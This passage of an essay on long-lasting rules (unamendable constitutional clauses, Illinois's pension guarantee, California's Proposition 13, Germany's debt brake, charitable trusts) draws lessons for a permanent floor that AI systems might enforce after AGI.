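The list can also grow. In 2015, the Court struck down an amendment that would have let a six-member commission choose judges. According to SCC Online's summary of the ruling, the basic structure includes the independence of the judiciary and the judges' leading role in appointing new judges. That role comes from a system the judges themselves had developed since 1981. According to Next IAS, most of the amendments the Court has struck down had reduced the courts' power.

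A floor could expand in the same way. "Nobody may hold unchecked power" is a short guarantee, but an enforcer could decide that it required one voting system, and then that the enforcer's own powers were essential.

### How long constitutions last

An unamendable clause normally disappears along with the constitution that contains it. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) studies how long constitutions last, using a dataset of national constitutions since 1789 that records when each began and ended and what it contained. It estimates how wars, other crises and the design of the document affect the risk that a country will replace its constitution.

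*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives an average lifespan of 17 years. For the later book, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), the publisher gives a median of nine years, while the Cline Center's page on the book gives nineteen. The gap may come from how each figure treats constitutions still in force, whose final lifespans are unknown.

Even the higher figure is very short for a floor meant to be permanent. If half of all constitutions ended within nineteen years and the yearly risk stayed constant, 2.6% would last 100 years and about one in 7 × 10¹⁵ would last 1,000. According to The Local's report on a paper by Ginsburg and Melton, 14 of 900 constitutions, or 1.6%, have lasted 100 years, though many of the 900 were adopted too recently to have reached that age.

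Elkins and his co-authors find that constitutions last longer if they are detailed and easy to amend, and if many groups took part in adopting them. People tend to replace a constitution they can't adapt to new circumstances. Ginsburg and Melton attribute the long life of Norway's constitution mainly to how easy it is to change. Members of parliament propose an amendment soon after one election and vote on it after the next. The US Constitution is an exception, which Elkins and his co-authors compare to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking. It has lasted even though it is hard to amend and short on detail, and relatively few people had a say in it.

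This kind of study can't establish that flexibility causes survival. Nobody assigns constitutions to countries at random, and peaceful countries whose politicians trust each other may be more willing to make amendment easy. Researchers can adjust for wealth or past instability, but trust is much harder to measure.

The study also measures how long constitutions last, not how long the rules inside them do. A country can replace its constitution and copy the old bill of rights into the new one, or keep the text and stop obeying it, as Honduras did. And a flexible constitution can contain a few rigid clauses. Germany and Norway both amend their constitutions often but have a core that can't be amended, so the finding isn't evidence against a minimal floor. It is better evidence against a long list of permanent rules that leaves people no way to adapt.

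### What if a rule had no exit?

These countries used similar legal devices to protect very different things, and the consequences depended mostly on what they protected. A guarantee for slave traders did harm from the first day, and better drafting would only have made it more effective. Germany's guarantee of human dignity has foreclosed little, because few Germans have wanted to do what it forbids. But these cases are famous, several of them because they led to a crisis. Most of the 212 constitutions with unamendable clauses have attracted far less attention, so these cases don't show how often such clauses go wrong.

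Formally permanent rules can end in several ways. The French parliament ignored one, Honduran judges reinterpreted another, and many others vanished when a country adopted a new constitution. Part of the harm from permanent rules has therefore come from breaking them, including through coups and captured courts. That harm was sometimes terrible, but breaking a bad rule at least stopped the rule from doing more.

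A floor enforced by AI might have none of these exits, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could last for millions of years. Suppose a bad rule loses one unit of value a year. With the nineteen-year median and a constant risk of replacement, a constitution lasts about 27 years on average, so the rule loses about 27 units. If AI enforced the rule for a million years, it would lose a million units, about 36,000 times as many. A good rule would also protect people for about 36,000 times as long.

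History is therefore a poor guide to the size of the loss, but a useful one to how drafters make mistakes and how someone might capture a floor's enforcer. Once the National Party had chosen the judges, it didn't need to change a word of the Honduran constitution. Anyone who could retrain the AI that interprets a floor wouldn't need to change the floor's wording either.

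## What have hard-to-change rules cost where the cost can be measured?

Most of the harm that followed when Honduran judges set aside the presidential term limit can't be measured in money. Hard-to-change rules about money are easier to study because budgets and house sales leave records. The closest parallel to a minimal floor is in Illinois, where the constitution guarantees a growing income to a particular group of living people.

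### Illinois: pensions that can only grow

Since 1970, a clause in the Illinois constitution has required that the benefits of public pensions "shall not be diminished or impaired". The protection begins on an employee's first day of work and covers pension rights the employee has yet to earn. If lawmakers later improve the benefits, they can't take the improvement back from anyone who has received it.

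Until 1989, a retiree's state pension in Illinois rose each year by 3% of its original amount. *State pensions*, an article from that year in the magazine *Illinois Issues*, explains that lawmakers changed this to 3% of the current amount, so the increases compound. Together with new yearly increases for surviving relatives, the change immediately added nearly $1 billion to what the pension funds owed. The Civic Federation, a Chicago research group, gives the example of a teacher who retired in 2018 on $55,596 a year. In the 25th year, the pension will be $113,015, compared with about $95,600 under the old rule.

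The 3% yearly increase is not linked to prices. If prices rise by 2% a year, the teacher's pension will buy 26% more in its 25th year than in its first, but if they rise by 4%, it will buy 21% less. In *Illinois Pensions in a Fiscal Context*, Brown and Dye (2015) compared the pension of a typical retiring teacher across 46 states. Illinois ranked 27th for the first year's payment, but the yearly increases raised it to 7th for the value of the whole pension.

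By June 2025, the five pension funds that the state pays for owed $143.5 billion more than they held, according to *Special Pension Briefing*, a report for the state legislature (Bae, Fast and colleagues, 2025). The state expects to pay the funds $11.9 billion in the 2027 budget year, but it would owe only $2.6 billion if they had no shortfall. With local pension funds included, the shortfall comes to $17,325 per resident, the highest figure of any state, according to *State and local governments report $1.55 trillion in net pension liabilities* (Christensen and Myers, 2026).

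In 2013, lawmakers tried to cut the debt by raising retirement ages, capping the salary that counts towards a pension and replacing the 3% increases with smaller ones. Their law would have reduced the shortfall by $21.4 billion. According to Brown and Dye, someone earning $40,000 would have lost about 5% of the pension's lifetime value, and someone earning $120,000 about 56%.

The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in *In re Pension Reform Litigation* (2015). The state had argued that a financial emergency allowed it to override the clause. The court answered that the clause has no exception for emergencies, and that lawmakers had largely caused this one themselves. Skeel (2015), in *Pension Protection in the Illinois Supreme Court*, was surprised by how far the ruling went, since it suggested that the state could never reduce these pensions, however bad its finances became.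 A year later, the court also rejected a law meant to rescue two Chicago pension funds (Fortune, *The Illinois Supreme Court Has Struck Down Chicago's Pension Rescue Plan*, 2016).

### How much of the debt did the clause cause?

Most of the $143.5 billion shortfall has causes other than the clause. Bae and colleagues attribute 47.2% of its growth since 1996 to the state paying in too little, and less than 5% to new benefit increases. The state's funds held about 42% of what they owed just before voters adopted the clause, and 41% in 2013. A separate fund for local government employees has the same constitutional protection and invests in the same markets, but it held 96.7% of what it owed in 2013. It bills local governments for their full contributions every year, and the state makes them pay.

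The drafters hoped the clause would force lawmakers to save for pensions, as they believed a similar clause had done in New York. But they guaranteed only the benefits. In 1998, the Illinois Supreme Court confirmed that the state has to pay the pensions but doesn't have to set the money aside in advance.

A better measure of the clause's cost is the saving it prevented. The 2013 law would have removed $21.4 billion, or about a fifth, from a shortfall of almost $100 billion. That money still does some good, though it goes to a retired teacher when it might have gone to a taxpayer or a school. In the sense used for a floor, value is foreclosed only to the extent that the money would have done more good elsewhere.

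The case for the guarantee is also strong. The employees had paid their full share, most of those outside the main state employees' fund have no federal Social Security pension, and a retired teacher can't go back and choose a different career. The US Supreme Court has said that a government "can always find a use for extra money", and a state that could cut pensions in any crisis would have less reason to avoid one.

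The clause protects only people who already have the job, so lawmakers were free to cut benefits for everyone hired from 2011 onwards. Brown and Dye report that the head of the teachers' fund warned these newer pensions could fall below the federal minimum for employees outside Social Security. Similarly, if a floor protected only people alive when AGI arrived and resources ran short, everyone born later could bear the whole cut.

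Pensions end when the pensioners and their surviving relatives die, but if people stopped ageing, a guarantee like this one could grow indefinitely. Suppose it begins at 1% of the economy's output and rises by 3% a year, while output rises by 2%. Its share of output would double every 71 years and reach 100% after about 470 years. If output grew by more than 3% a year, the share would shrink. Guaranteeing a fixed percentage of output, or of stars, would avoid this problem.

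### California: a tax limit that rewards staying put

In 1978, California voters passed Proposition 13, which caps property tax at 1% of a property's assessed value. The assessed value can rise by no more than 2% a year until the property is sold, when it resets to the market price. Suppose someone buys a house for $200,000 and prices rise by 6% a year. After 30 years, the owner pays about $3,600 a year in tax, while someone who has just bought an identical house next door pays about $11,500. Owners who move lose their low tax bill, so they have a reason to stay in homes that no longer suit them.

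The published version of *Property Tax Limitations and Mobility* (Wasi and White, 2005) reports that between 1970 and 2000, the average time Californian owners stayed in their homes grew by 0.66 years, or 6%, relative to other states. The effect was much larger where California's property tax limit saved owners more. It lengthened stays by 0.11 years in inland cities such as Bakersfield, where it saved owners about $110 a year, and by two to three years on the coast, where it saved them thousands of dollars a year.

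That pattern suggests the tax rule was responsible, but house prices also rose fastest on the coast, and high prices can discourage moving for other reasons. Ferreira's *You Can Take It with You* avoids this problem by comparing homeowners on either side of age 55, when two later amendments begin to let people take their low tax bill to a new home. Those aged 55 moved about 25% more often than those aged 54, even though little else changes between those ages.

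The gap in raw figures is wider. In 2024, the typical Los Angeles homeowner had owned their home for 19.4 years, compared with 11.8 nationally, according to Redfin's *The Typical U.S. Homeowner Stays Put For 11.8 Years*. Proposition 13 can explain only part of this difference, since homes in Los Angeles are also unusually expensive.

Recent buyers and people who relied on the lost revenue bear most of the cost of Proposition 13. California's tax revenue fell from 13% of personal income in 1978 to 10% in 1979. Picker points out in *The Lock-in Effect of California's Proposition 13* that the rule also shifts money from inland communities to richer ones on the coast. Its defenders answer that owners get no cash when their house rises in price, so without it a retired couple could be taxed out of their home. In 1992, the US Supreme Court upheld Proposition 13 against a challenge from a buyer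 who paid about five times as much tax as some neighbours with similar houses, accepting that a state may want stable neighbourhoods. Picker leaves open whether the stability has been worth the cost.

In 1986, voters also passed an amendment that let children inherit their parents' low tax bill, even if they rented the house out. In 2020, voters limited this to children who live in the home.

### Germany: a limit on borrowing

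Germany added a "debt brake" to its constitution in 2009. The brake limited federal borrowing to 0.35% of national income a year, with adjustments for recessions, and eventually barred the states from borrowing in normal times. Parliament could suspend the limit in an emergency, and did so from 2020 to 2023 because of the pandemic and the energy crisis.

In 2024, two research institutes, one close to trade unions and the other to employers, jointly estimated that Germany needed about €600 billion of extra public investment over ten years to repair and modernise such things as railways, schools and local roads. The estimate doesn't measure how much of that gap the debt brake caused. Years before the brake was adopted in 2009, many local governments were already investing too little to replace worn-out buildings and roads. From 2014 to 2019, the federal government balanced its budget even though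 the rule would have let it borrow more.

Supporters argue that the debt brake kept borrowing cheap. Germany's government debt fell from about 80% of national income in 2010 to about 60% in 2019, which made it easier to borrow heavily during the pandemic. But the European Central Bank was also holding interest rates down across the eurozone, so the debt brake was not the only reason Germany's rates were low.

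A better clue to how much interest the debt brake had been saving Germany came in March 2025, when the likely governing parties announced that they would loosen it. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds jumped by about 0.3 percentage points in a day, which would add €1.5 billion a year to the cost of borrowing €500 billion. Some of the jump may have reflected hopes of faster growth, in which case the debt brake had been saving Germany less than that.

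The amendment exempted most defence spending, created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and allowed the states to borrow a little. It needed a two-thirds majority in parliament. Germany had just held an election, and within weeks parties outside the deal would hold slightly more than a third of the seats, enough to block the amendment. Its supporters therefore recalled the outgoing parliament and passed it there.

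### Trusts that outlive their purpose

A charitable trust can last forever, so donors can control how trustees spend their money centuries after they die. Courts limit this control with a doctrine called *cy-près* ("as near as possible"). If a trust's purpose becomes impossible or unlawful, a judge may redirect the money to a similar one. Francis Jackson of Boston left money to campaign against slavery. The United States abolished slavery before his trustees had spent it, and in 1867 a Massachusetts court redirected it to help people who had been freed.

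Courts have been much less willing to step in when a purpose is merely wasteful. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth around $10 million to help the needy and support other good causes in Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. A takeover soon raised their value to more than $250 million. The foundation in charge wanted to spend some of the money in poorer parts of the San Francisco Bay Area, where it expected to do more good. In 1986, a court refused to allow this because the foundation could still spend the money in Marin.

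Trusts with harmful purposes have had mixed outcomes. Stephen Girard's will of 1830 founded a Philadelphia school for poor white orphan boys, and federal courts opened it to Black pupils in 1968. In Macon, Georgia, a senator left a park for white residents. When the city could no longer keep Black people out, the state's courts followed his wishes so closely that they ended the trust and gave the land to his heirs, and everyone in Macon lost the park. The US Supreme Court let that decision stand in 1970.

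If judges enforcing a floor followed the same doctrine, they could replace a guarantee that had become impossible to carry out, but not one that still worked and used up resources that could be put to far better use. On a fussy moral view, where a few uses of resources are much better than the rest, that kind of waste could account for most of the value a floor forecloses.

### Do strict amendment rules prevent change?

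The loss from a bad rule depends on how long it lasts, which may depend on how hard the rule is to change. In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), the political scientist Donald Lutz compared American states and a number of countries and found that people amend a constitution less often if the procedure is difficult, and more often if the document is long.

Ginsburg and Melton disagree in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015). They show that rankings of amendment difficulty often conflict, and argue that a country's "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether changing the constitution is normal, matters more than the formal procedure. They measure this culture roughly by how often a country amended its previous constitution, and find that this predicts later amendments better than the procedure does.

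Australia and Switzerland have amended their constitutions at very different rates under similar rules. In both countries, an amendment needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority in most states or cantons. Australians have approved only eight amendments since 1901, whereas the Swiss amended their 1874 constitution well over a hundred times before replacing it in 1999. One important difference is that Swiss citizens can force a vote by collecting signatures, while in Australia only parliament can propose a change. Past amendments are also an imperfect measure of culture, since a country may copy its old procedure into its new constitution, and that procedure may have affected how often it amended the old one.

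Arizona's constitution protects public pensions in almost the same words as Illinois's, but Arizona has reduced some of its pension benefits. Its highest court blocked a cut to yearly increases in 2014. Two years later, police and firefighters' unions supported an amendment that replaced their members' increases with smaller ones linked to prices, and voters approved it. Illinois, which had no such agreement with the people whose benefits were at stake, still has its clause and its 3% yearly increases.

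Drafters therefore can't tell how rigid a floor will be from its wording alone. A clause that takes a two-thirds vote to amend might change every year in one society and never in another. If AI systems enforced the procedure exactly, culture would still affect how often people tried to change the floor, but people without the votes to change a rule would have fewer ways around it.

### What made a guarantee expensive?

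Automatic increases were costly when they weren't tied to available resources. Illinois promised to raise pensions by 3% a year whatever happened to prices or tax revenue, and California let assessed property values rise by only 2% a year however fast house prices rose. The gaps between pensions and revenue, and between assessed and market values, then widened without any further vote.

Narrow wording added to the cost when drafters specified only part of what they wanted. Illinois guaranteed pensions but not setting aside the money to pay for them, and Buck's will named a county although her broader aim was to help people. A flexible standard such as "enough for a good life" would avoid this mistake, but only if nobody took control of the body that interpreted it.

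The value of an emergency exception is harder to judge. Germany could borrow freely in the pandemic because its rule had one. Illinois's rule had none, and the state lost a chance to cut its shortfall by about a fifth. But a government may misuse an exception. In 2021, the German government moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, and the Federal Constitutional Court cancelled the transfer two years later. If a guarantee capped a ruler's power, an exception that let the ruler suspend the cap could destroy the guarantee.

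Like the famous unamendable clauses, these rules are well known partly because they caused trouble. They also applied to only part of the world. People who dislike Illinois's taxes can move to Indiana, but nobody could move away from a floor that covered every reachable galaxy.

The difference in timescale is a much bigger problem. The Illinois clause is 56 years old, and a floor that lasted 10 billion years would last about 180 million times as long. We could learn little about such a period from even a perfect record. If ten similar guarantees had each lasted 50 years without a disaster, that record would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a 0.6% risk of disaster each year. At that rate, only about one guarantee in 400 would go a thousand years without one.
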